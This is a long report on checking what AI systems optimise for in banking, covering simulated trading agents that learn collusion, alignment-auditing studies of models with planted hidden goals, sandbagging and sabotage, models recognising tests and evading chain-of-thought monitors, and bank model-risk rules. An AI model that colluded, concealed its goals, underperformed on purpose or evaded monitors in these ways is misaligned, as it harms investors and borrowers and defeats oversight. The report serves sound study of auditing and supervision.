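Even a reward that accurately reflects a trading desk's goal can lead to conduct that the firm and its regulator do not want. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which each agent's reward was its own trading profit. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

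The baseline market has two agents that know an asset's value, v, at the end of the period. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but not to news. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders from the agents and noise traders. An agent that buys x units at price p earns (v − p)x. Large orders move the price against both agents, so they would earn more together if each traded less. But each can gain in the short run by trading more.

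The agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation. After a trade, an agent updates the entry for the action it took:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + ρ × best value in the next situation).

Here α is the weight on the latest result and ρ is the weight on the future. An agent's situation consisted of the previous price, the previous asset value and the current asset value. The agents at first acted mostly at random, then gradually shifted to the actions with the highest values. Each experiment had 1,000 separate sessions, and a session counted as settled only after both agents' strategies had stayed the same for a million consecutive periods.

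With little random trading and many investors who ignored news, the agents earned about 10% more than they would have in competition, roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. To find out why, the researchers forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period. That agent gained at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The agents had learned something very like a cartel's punishment for cheating. When the researchers removed the previous price from the information the agents used, the collusion disappeared.

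Profits were also above the competitive level when random trading was heavy, but for a different reason. If noise traders happen to trade in the same direction as an agent's large order, the agent loses heavily, lowers its estimate of that action's value and rarely tries it again. If a large order does well by chance, the agent repeats it until the estimate falls to a realistic level. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect, so both agents drift towards small orders. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more, it earned more and the other did not react.

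The punishment result is a specification gap because each agent performs well on its reward, but the reward omits the firm's duty to compete fairly. The result under heavy random trading also involves a behaviour gap, because each agent has failed to learn that it could earn more by trading more. A firm could find this out by forcing larger orders in a simulation, but it might see no reason to try when its profits are already above the competitive level.

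In both cases, collusion made the market less liquid and prices less informative, and the agents profited at other investors' expense. In the simulation with little random trading, each agent made an average profit of about 54 in the model's units, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because it means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was none. They accept part of this objection, noting that competition law focuses on communication or shared intent and so largely fails to cover such conduct, and that the result under heavy random trading might not count as collusion under an earlier definition. Brown's objection bears on whether anyone broke the law, but it does not change the other investors' losses.

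A stronger reason for caution is that all this happened in a simulation, mostly with two simple agents. The working paper shows that profit-seeking agents can learn to collude, but not that they have done so in a live market. Collusion generally weakened as the researchers added agents, up to nine. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared, although Dou and colleagues report that in July 2025 the *American Economic Review* asked them to revise and resubmit it.

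Validation could easily miss such conduct. The usual test runs an agent on historical prices, which don't react to its trades, and gives it no rival to cooperate with or punish. A better test would put several agents in a simulated market and disturb one of them. Researchers already do this with pricing algorithms. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, an algorithm cut its price after a rival's cut and generally raised it after a rival's increase.

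Such a simulation still requires the firm to guess what its rivals use. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data, or running the same underlying model, may make the same errors, and a firm cannot detect this by examining only its own agent. Limiting an agent's memory might stop it from learning to punish rivals, but Dou and colleagues warn that this could also strengthen the learning bias that produced high profits without any punishment.

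## Checking what a language-model agent pursues

A firm that builds its own trading agent can read the reward in the code, even if the agent then behaves differently. A language-model agent has no equivalent line of code. For example, a bank might use one to service personal loans. The agent reads messages from customers who have fallen behind on payments, looks up their accounts, offers repayment plans from an approved list and closes each case once the customer accepts. The bank instructs it in writing to resolve cases quickly and treat customers fairly.

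### Why no document states the objective

The bank adds those instructions to a model that the vendor has already trained, first to predict text and then on human ratings and other rewards. The vendor trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The other rewards often come from completing tasks, such as writing code that passes tests. All this training affects what the agent does, but the bank's files contain only its own instructions (the system prompt), the tools and the customer's case.

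The vendor's training can conflict with what a bank needs. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this "objective bias". Finance requires risk management and compliance, but vendors train mostly for plausible text and human approval, and a confident, specific answer tends to earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Researchers seldom discuss the problem. Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that none of the five biases they examined was discussed in more than 28% of the papers.

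Suppose a borrower writes that she has lost her job. The bank's policy allows a payment holiday, but only after she sends documents, which takes a week. The agent offers her a standard plan with slightly lower payments, she accepts, and the case closes in four minutes. The word "quickly" in the agent's instructions may have caused this, in which case the bank has a specification gap. Or the model may tend to give a firm answer when it should ask for more information, which would be a behaviour gap and would remain after the bank deleted the word.

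The bank can test this by running the same 200 past cases with and without "quickly", several times each because the agent's replies vary. If the agent offers payment holidays in 10% of cases with the word and 30% without it, the instruction explains much of the problem. If the rate is 10% either way, the cause is something else, perhaps the model or how the bank described the approved plans. The test only works for a cause that somebody already suspects.

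### Searching for a planted goal

An alignment audit is a structured search for goals that nobody intended the model to have. To test these searches, researchers plant a goal in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, the planted goal was to exploit flaws in a reward model, and the model had also been trained to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams detected the goal. The AI developer Anthropic has used a game of this kind to compare auditing tools. Its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the tools that succeeded in earlier experiments did so by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the training data behind it. A bank that buys a model from a vendor will rarely see that data.

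Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a set of 56 models that an automated investigator can audit repeatedly. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, a model Meta released publicly, and made four versions of it for each of 14 planted behaviours. These behaviours included agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations, and presenting code as complete when it only contained the expected test answers. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

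The investigator was itself a language-model agent. It questioned a model, used whatever tool it had, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of tool and model 16 times.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
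| Chat and a tool that steers the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and records of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and many replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat and many messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text, without the chat format | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and the tool returned all the results. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. It often ignored the techniques, and it never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools did harm because the investigator followed false leads from them. For example, the steered models often admitted to misconduct they did not engage in.

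These averages combine very different results for different models. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from examples and had the stronger training, and on these models no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which kind best resembles a future commercial model.

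The results are somewhat encouraging for institutions because the best tools don't require access to the model's internal workings. But the auditor must be able to write the start of the model's reply or bypass the chat format, and a vendor may not allow either.

To make models describe their own behaviour, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Introspection Adapters*) modified one model in hundreds of known ways, then trained a small add-on that makes each version report how it had changed. With this add-on, the investigator succeeded in 59% of its AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, but plain-text continuation reaches 58.0% in the figures above, so the advantage may be slight.

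They also tried the add-on on a reconstruction of the Marks model, which had 52 related behaviours. The model described 16 of them with the add-on and two without it, but it never stated that it was optimising for the reward model's scores. An auditor would have learned about some of the model's odd habits but not the reason for them.

Anthropic's newer tool looks for the explanation in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing a reply. One copy of the model turns activations into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, on the assumption that a good description preserves the information. Anthropic tested the tool on a model in which a single motivation produced dozens of habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without seeing the training data, an auditor identified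 the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and less than 3% without it, so most attempts failed even with the tool.

### When there is no answer key

All these success rates can be calculated only when someone already knows the right answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an audit of 14 leading models with no planted behaviours. Starting from 111 instructions, the automated auditor elicited deception, subversion of oversight and cooperation with misuse. Nobody knows how many such behaviours there were to find, so that audit has no comparable score. In July 2026 Anthropic also described cases of leading models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

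An AuditBench run can count as successful with nine wrong guesses and one right one. A bank has no answer key, so it would have to investigate all ten without knowing whether any was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually from ordinary training. The answer key itself can be unreliable. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers screened 13 AuditBench models and required each to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than a control model. Only seven passed, so an investigator who reports nothing unusual about one of the other six may be right.

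Audits can also produce false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to identify models that deliberately perform below their ability in tests. They received five models, two of which did this. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. An opposing team had built all five models to mislead them, so cases that arise by accident may be easier to detect. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both underperforming models but also improved some normal ones, so removing an unwanted behaviour can be easier than proving it was there.

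Auditors do much better when a model does not try to hide its objective. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. One researcher used these conversations to classify all five models correctly within two hours.

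The automated report alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage, but it was lost in the overall summary and the average scores. The researcher found it by reading the lowest-scoring conversations. A risk committee that sees only its loan agent's average conduct score could miss similar evidence.

The saboteurs mostly behaved normally outside Anthropic's own work, and Treutlein and colleagues concluded that they would be hard to distinguish from benign models without data from the relevant setting. A vendor's general audit may likewise reveal little about how an agent treats borrowers in arrears. None of these audits tested an agent in a bank, an insurer or a hospital, so an institution has to check on its own cases whether the results apply.

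Even if the loan agent handles 300 randomly chosen cases of the bank's own without misleading anyone, the bank can be only 95% confident that the agent misleads fewer than about 1% of borrowers. At 20,000 cases a month, it could still mislead nearly 200 borrowers a month. This estimate also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers.

### Tests that a model can recognise

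Anthropic used its activation-reading tool to look for signs that its Claude models had recognised a test. These signs appeared 16% of the time in an exercise that checks for destructive actions during coding, although the model's written output never mentioned any suspicion. They appeared on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. These percentages are rough because the tool sometimes produces false details and programming problems differ from ordinary conversations in many ways.

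Recognising a test matters if it changes what the agent does. Suppose the loan agent misleads 4% of real borrowers but never does so in a test it recognises. If it recognises 26% of tests at random, the bank will measure a rate of about 3% and probably investigate. But recognition may well not be random. The most revealing tests give the agent something to gain by misbehaving, such as a chance to close a case at once by misstating the rules when nobody seems to be checking. These tests are also the most contrived, so they may be easier to recognise. If the agent recognised only those tests, the measured rate could fall to zero.

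A dispute about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how hard such results are to interpret. In one test, OpenAI planted an illicit shortcut in some difficult security problems. Astra never tried to use it, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that in at least half of its attempts Astra wrote about how it would be graded, and so probably recognised the test. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that avoids cheating from one that does so only when it might be caught, though this doesn't prove that Astra would have cheated otherwise. OpenAI revised its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

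A bank can make tests harder for the agent to recognize by building them from real past cases and keeping the system prompt, tools and data formats the same as in live use. The bank can also have the agent draft replies to live cases while staff continue to send their own. After launch, reviewing a random sample of live cases gives better evidence than any test, although by then some borrowers may have received bad advice.

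### Written reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Kong and colleagues warn against treating this text as a transparent trace of how a model reached its decision, and cite earlier research in which models justified their answers after the fact. If the loan agent writes that it refused a payment holiday because the borrower's income was too high, a reviewer can test that reason by lowering the income in the file and running the case again. If the agent still refuses, income was not the whole reason.

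Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that it tested the model with and without such pressure, and that its standard evaluations showed a decline from earlier models.

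OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Both findings can be true, but if the flags depended partly on the written reasoning, a model that reveals less there would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

A model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. According to the publication Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. Choosing a repayment plan is probably no harder than solving those problems. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) covers a related concern about looped Transformers, a design in which the model passes information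 through the same layers repeatedly before it produces text. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning.

OpenAI concluded that the field needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Institutions already have one useful alternative in their system logs, which record what the agent looked up, which plan it offered and what it changed in the account. Although the logs don't show why the agent acted, they don't depend on what it says about itself.

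### Agents that discriminate together

A bank may divide loan servicing among several agents and check each one separately. Suppose one agent decides whether a message is a request for help, another whether the borrower's documents are sufficient, and a third whether to grant a payment holiday. The bank allows the pass rates for two groups of borrowers to differ by up to five percentage points at each step. If every agent passes 90% of the first group and 85% of the second, each meets the limit. But 73% of the first group and 61% of the second get through all three steps, a gap of more than 11 points.

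de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, describe another way this can happen. The three researchers, who work at Santander's AI lab, imagined credit-scoring components that lower an applicant's score when they are uncertain about it:

cautious score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty.

Here λ measures how cautious the component is. Suppose two applicants each have an estimate of 0.60, and the pass mark is 0.45. One has a long credit history and an uncertainty of 0.30, and the other has a short history and an uncertainty of 0.65. If λ is 0.3, their cautious scores are 0.51 and about 0.41, so only the first gets the loan. The local check requires applicants with equal cautious scores to be treated equally, and both decisions comply.

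The researchers simulated 200 such components and two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. The gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 0.05 to 0.41 without any violation of the local check. Much of that growth follows from the set-up, because the components became steadily more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. A single component using the formula would also produce a gap. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the check's weakness than of any effect of agents interacting, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues don't present it as an estimate of what happens in real lending.

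The remedy in both examples is to measure outcomes for each group at the end of the whole process. In the simulation, a rule that reduced some components' authority whenever the gap between groups exceeded 0.05 kept the gap at 0.052. That rule always had the exact gap to work from, while a bank would have to rely on late results and uncertain information about who belongs to which group.

### Limiting what an agent may do

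Because audits miss so much, a bank might stop trying to find out what its agent pursues and focus on what it can do. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability (the actions it can perform) from its authority (the actions it may perform in a given context). The loan agent may be capable of changing an interest rate, but the bank's systems can reject any change outside the approved plans. This limit works whatever the agent's goal is and whether or not it recognises tests, and a reviewer can check it by trying to get past it. A bank would be wise to rely on permissions first for payments, account closures and other actions that are hard to reverse.

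Permissions do much less to prevent harm that an agent can cause while staying within them. To be useful, the loan agent has to choose among the approved plans and explain them to borrowers, so it can steer every borrower towards the plan that closes the case fastest without exceeding its authority. Even if the bank requires a person to approve each refusal of a payment holiday, the agent can avoid that review by not telling borrowers that they could ask for one.

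Agents' permissions can also combine to allow actions that nobody authorised. Suppose a bank lets one agent read customers' records and another send emails to outside firms. If the first can pass text to the second, together they can disclose a borrower's finances, though neither has permission to do so alone. Reviewers therefore have to test sequences of actions across agents as well as check each agent's permissions.

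Human approval depends on reviewers who can still judge the cases. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues observe that a credit analyst who has not exercised judgement for years cannot meaningfully review a credit agent. They recommend regular practice on realistic cases and a baseline test of reviewers' skills before automation begins.

The authority an institution grants an agent also depends on evidence about the agent's behaviour. The researchers set out five levels, from an agent whose every output a person must review to one that people audit only afterwards. An agent would move up only with formal human approval and, where the stakes are material, independent validation. It would lose authority if its behaviour drifted, which the researchers propose detecting by comparing the mix of actions it takes with the mix the institution expects. In a simulation designed so that harmless actions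 shifted first, this method gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions.

For the loan agent, such a monitor would raise an alarm if payment holidays fell from 20% to 8% of offers, even if every offer was permitted. It would miss an agent that kept the share at 20% but gave the holidays to the borrowers who complained most instead of those who had lost their jobs.

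## Bank rules on model risk

A bank that wants to check what its models optimise for can start from guidance that supervisors wrote for ordinary statistical models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued this guidance in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the guidance in 2017, and the full text appears in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a much shorter text, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk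 Management* (2026).

Both versions refer to a model's "design objective" without defining it. A bank could take the phrase to mean the model's purpose, such as finding people who will repay a loan, or its training target, such as default within a year. Validators have to look for a specification gap under the first reading, but under the second they can accept the target as given and check only how well the model meets it.

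### A loan model from purpose to monitoring

Suppose a bank builds a model to help it make three-year personal loans to people who will repay in full. Its developers label a past borrower as having defaulted if she fell 90 days behind within the first twelve months, because waiting three years for every label would mean training the model only on old loans. The bank declines anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 5%. The figures below are invented.

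| Applicants | Default in year one | Default in years two and three | Default over the whole loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job, some late bills | 6% | 3% | 9% |
| Clean record, job contract ending in about a year | 4% | 11% | 15% |

If the model predicts its label perfectly, it scores the permanent employees at 6% and the contract workers at 4%, so the bank refuses the permanent employees and lends to the contract workers. The bank then has 150 defaults per thousand loans, when it could have had 90.

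In both versions of the guidance, the agencies described a statement of purpose as the start of an effective development process. In 2026 they added that it supports the later choice of data, methods and tests. The bank might write "predict default on personal loans", which fits a twelve-month label as well as a three-year one. A more specific statement, such as "identify applicants likely to repay in full over three years", would let a reviewer check whether the label matches the purpose. Neither version of the guidance specifies who should write or approve the statement.

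The developers then choose the label, a step on which the 2011 guidance was more demanding than the 2026 guidance. Under the 2011 guidance, banks had to ensure that any data proxies were "carefully identified, justified, and documented". Default in the first year, used as a stand-in for default over three years, is such a proxy, so the developers would have had to justify it in writing. The 2026 guidance does not mention proxies. The agencies say that testing may include a critical assessment of data quality and relevance, and a careful developer could raise the label there.

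In 2011 the agencies also called comparison with alternative approaches a fundamental part of sound modelling. In 2026 it became one of several activities that testing may include. The comparison would take this bank little effort. Its developers could take loans made four years ago, train one model to predict first-year defaults and another to predict defaults over the whole term, and see which applicants the two models rank differently.

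The lending team is unlikely to ask for that comparison, since first-year defaults are low and the team may earn its bonuses on first-year results. The 2011 text warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that favour them, and may wrongly conclude from good results that model risk is low. In the 2026 text, the agencies still welcome questions from business managers but no longer include this warning.

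Both versions of the guidance divide the validators' work into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. For outcomes analysis, the validators compare predicted defaults with actual ones. If they count defaults in the first twelve months, they find 6% and 4%, as the model predicted, and it passes. In 2011 the agencies cautioned that early results cannot replace back-testing over a model's full forecast period. But this model forecasts only twelve months, so the validators could test it over its full period without looking at the third year of a loan.

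Validators have a better chance of noticing a poorly chosen label when they review conceptual soundness. The agencies expect that review to cover the selection of data and the main modelling choices, which surely include the label. A validator with the expertise and standing that effective challenge requires would ask why the bank predicts defaults in only the first year of a three-year loan. In the 2026 text, the agencies also allow less searching reviews. They suggest that for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind the model. Neither method would reveal that one year is too short, because an interpretability tool would show how job type affects the score, and a rival model trained on the same first-year defaults would give similar results to the bank's own.

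The approver decides whether the bank may use the model. In 2011 the agencies told banks to forbid or tightly restrict the use of a model with significant deficiencies until they had fixed it. The 2026 text allows more exceptions. An urgent business need can justify using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. These provisions help only if a validator has recorded the label as a deficiency, because otherwise the approver sees an accurate model and a report that lists no problems.

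Once the model is in use, monthly monitoring confirms the same result. The bank sees first-year defaults close to 4%, and because it lends to almost none of the applicants the model rejects, it cannot see that they would have done better. Losses appear in the second and third years, when managers may blame the economy.

Loan officers' decisions to overrule the model are another source of evidence. The 2011 guidance told banks to track these overrides, because a model probably needs revision if people consistently improve on it. Suppose experienced officers approve some permanent employees whom the model rejects. Within one year, 6% of these loans default, compared with 4% of the loans the model approves. Within three years, the figures are 9% and 15%. A bank that judges overrides by the model's label, default within one year, would therefore tell its best officers to stop overruling the model.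 The 2026 text does not mention overrides.

A bank could fully follow either version and still keep its twelve-month label. But under the 2011 guidance, its developers would have had to justify using the label as a proxy, and a reviewer could have asked to see the justification.

### What the agencies changed in 2026

In 2011 bank regulators defined a model as any quantitative method that used statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into numerical estimates. The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC now count a method as a model only if it is "complex". They exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

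Under the narrower definition, a bank might leave a model's decision threshold out of validation, even though the threshold determines which applicants the bank turns away. A rule that declines everyone with a score above 5% is deterministic, and if a manager picked 5% to match the number of applications that staff can process, the bank might treat it as an ordinary software setting. If the bank instead derived the 5% from the costs of default and lost business, the rule rests on economic reasoning and arguably belongs to the model. The agencies do not discuss thresholds, so this exclusion is only a possible reading of the definition.

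The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. Smaller ones may still need it if their models are unusually numerous and complex, or if they do business outside traditional community banking. The FDIC's version of the old guidance set the threshold at $1 billion, with a similar exception. Smaller banks may well buy their credit models from the same vendors as larger ones, so the threshold does not separate simple models from complex ones.

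The agencies also state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", the formal finding by which examiners tell a bank to correct something. In a footnote, they add that they may still act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. So examiners could not criticize the loan bank merely for failing to follow the guidance on conceptual soundness. They could act if losses on its three-year loans grew large enough to make its lending unsafe, but by then the bank would already have made the loans.

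A smaller change, to the definition of model risk, may matter more to customers. In 2011 the agencies defined it as the potential for "adverse consequences", and their examples included damage to a bank's reputation. It now means the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. The permanent employees whom the bank refuses suffer most of the harm from the twelve-month label, and under the new definition that harm counts only to the extent that it costs the bank money. Fair-lending and consumer-protection laws still apply, but they would help only if the refusals broke one of them. On the same day the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance issues, and the new text has nothing specific to credit scoring.

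The agencies kept one idea almost word for word, which is that a sound model whose accurate outputs match its design objective "can exhibit high model risk if it is misapplied or misused". This sentence gives a supervisor the best basis for raising a specification gap. On this wording, the cost-predicting algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was sound for forecasting budgets but risky for allocating nurses. A model of first-year default would be sound for forecasting next year's losses but risky for deciding on three-year loans. To apply the sentence, however, someone has to state the design objective precisely enough to see that the use departs from it.

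The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling these systems "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, including machine-learning credit models. For the excluded systems, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls. A bank can't be criticised for ignoring the guidance on its loan model, but if it replaces that model with a language-model agent, the guidance no longer applies, even though the agent's objective is harder to inspect.

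### What the two versions ask of the board

Under the 2011 guidance, directors and senior managers were to establish a framework for managing model risk across the whole bank. The board could delegate the running of the framework to senior management but remained "ultimately responsible", in the words of the FDIC's text. The board or its delegates were to approve the policies and review them every year. Senior managers had to report regularly to the board on significant model risk, both from individual models and in total. Directors were to make sure that this risk stayed within their tolerance and order changes where necessary.

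The 2026 guidance mentions neither a bank's board nor its senior management. The agencies ask for clear roles and "well-defined accountability", but let each bank decide who fills those roles. Under the 2011 guidance, senior management had to be fully informed of a model's limitations when the bank lacked the data to validate it properly. Now a bank that uses a model before validation is complete informs "relevant stakeholders". Internal audit also used to report its findings on models to the board or its delegate. The 2026 guidance describes internal audit's role only where it "is part of" a bank's model risk management.

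Directors are still responsible for the bank under company law and other supervisory rules. The old guidance did not expect them to examine a label, but it did provide for a regular report to them on the bank's most important models. A director who saw in that report that the bank judged three-year loans by their first year might well have asked why. Many large banks will probably keep the report because their policies already require it, but the new guidance does not advise against dropping it.

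### The OCC's framework for AI agents

The OCC partly filled the gap for agents on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as the federal government's term. The bulletin gives examiners a framework for reviewing a bank's AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC did not join in issuing the bulletin.

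The OCC explains in the framework that the April principles apply to non-generative and non-agentic systems, which makes the new document more applicable to generative and agentic ones. The framework does not create obligations. Banks need not use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Mayer Brown notes that its language is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, since examiners may use it in their reviews.

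The framework's sixteen components are grouped under six pillars. The table applies each pillar to the loan-servicing agent described earlier, which offers repayment plans to borrowers who are behind on their payments.

| Pillar | What it covers | A question about the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the agent may take | May it change an interest rate? |
| Risk | The consequences of an output or action that is unfit for purpose | What happens to a borrower who gets the wrong plan? |
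| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Who approves a refusal? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | Which executive answers for it? |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and repairing failures while business continues | Can staff take over if the bank switches it off? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Who has tested its limits since the last update? |

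The OCC also outlines four illustrative tiers of risk. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 4, the lowest, covers systems under human control that expose no customer or financial data, while Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and attaches no fixed controls to any tier.

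A system's tier depends on what it could do and how closely people supervise it, regardless of how technically sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This seems inconsistent with the April guidance, which might exclude the same agent as too simple to count as a model.

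The OCC defines the "purpose" pillar narrowly, as the actions that the system "is permitted to execute" rather than what it optimises for. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what the system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. Most of these items are permissions. For the loan agent, the bank would record that it may offer plans from the approved list and must refer anything else to staff. An agent that steers every borrower to the plan that closes the case fastest would still comply with these terms.

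The exception is "what the system is designed to do", which a bank could answer with a list of tasks or a purpose. Greenberg Traurig advises banks to document purpose and boundaries "in testable terms". For the loan agent, that might mean telling at least 95% of borrowers who report losing a job about payment holidays. An examiner could check this against the agent's conversations. But the framework, as the law firms summarise it, does not call for a bank to compare the documented purpose with the agent's instructions or the rewards the vendor used in training.

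The OCC gives more attention to the behaviour gap. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises the limits of validating a system at a single point in time when its outputs vary or when new prompts and vendor updates change how it behaves. Greenberg Traurig reports that the framework covers adversarial testing and the use of one language model to judge another. The National Law Review adds that an agent can work normally in a technical sense while taking harmful actions, so uptime figures are little evidence that it is safe. According to Morrison Foerster, the monitoring component covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events is sensible because average scores hid sabotage in the audit by Treutlein and colleagues.

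These tests require a standard of good behaviour. If the bank has told the loan agent only to resolve cases quickly, an examiner can confirm that it does so reliably, for every kind of borrower and under attack. The OCC leaves it to the bank to decide whether speed was the right instruction.

Morrison Foerster reports that, under the OCC's framework for AI agents at national banks, directors and senior managers may set an appetite for AI risk, name accountable executives and receive information on material uses, although the OCC does not require a separate risk appetite for AI. Directors therefore have a possible role under this framework that they do not have under the guidance on the credit models that decide most loans.

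### Rules in four other countries

Supervisors elsewhere still include the board in their rules, and some ask for more detail about a model's objective. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, comes closest to separating purpose from specified objective. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. It calls for a clear statement of each model's purpose and of its design objectives. A bank that wrote "repayment over three years" under purpose and "default within twelve months" under design objectives would have documented its specification gap.

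SS1/23 also makes the board responsible for a bank's model risk framework and requires a named senior manager to be accountable for it. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative outputs, so a language model is not excluded merely because it produces text. The PRA leaves validators to decide how far to question a bank's stated design objective.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions must have a clear reason and purpose for a model before they develop it. This requirement helps when nobody has stated the purpose, but the loan bank knew its purpose and still chose a poor label.

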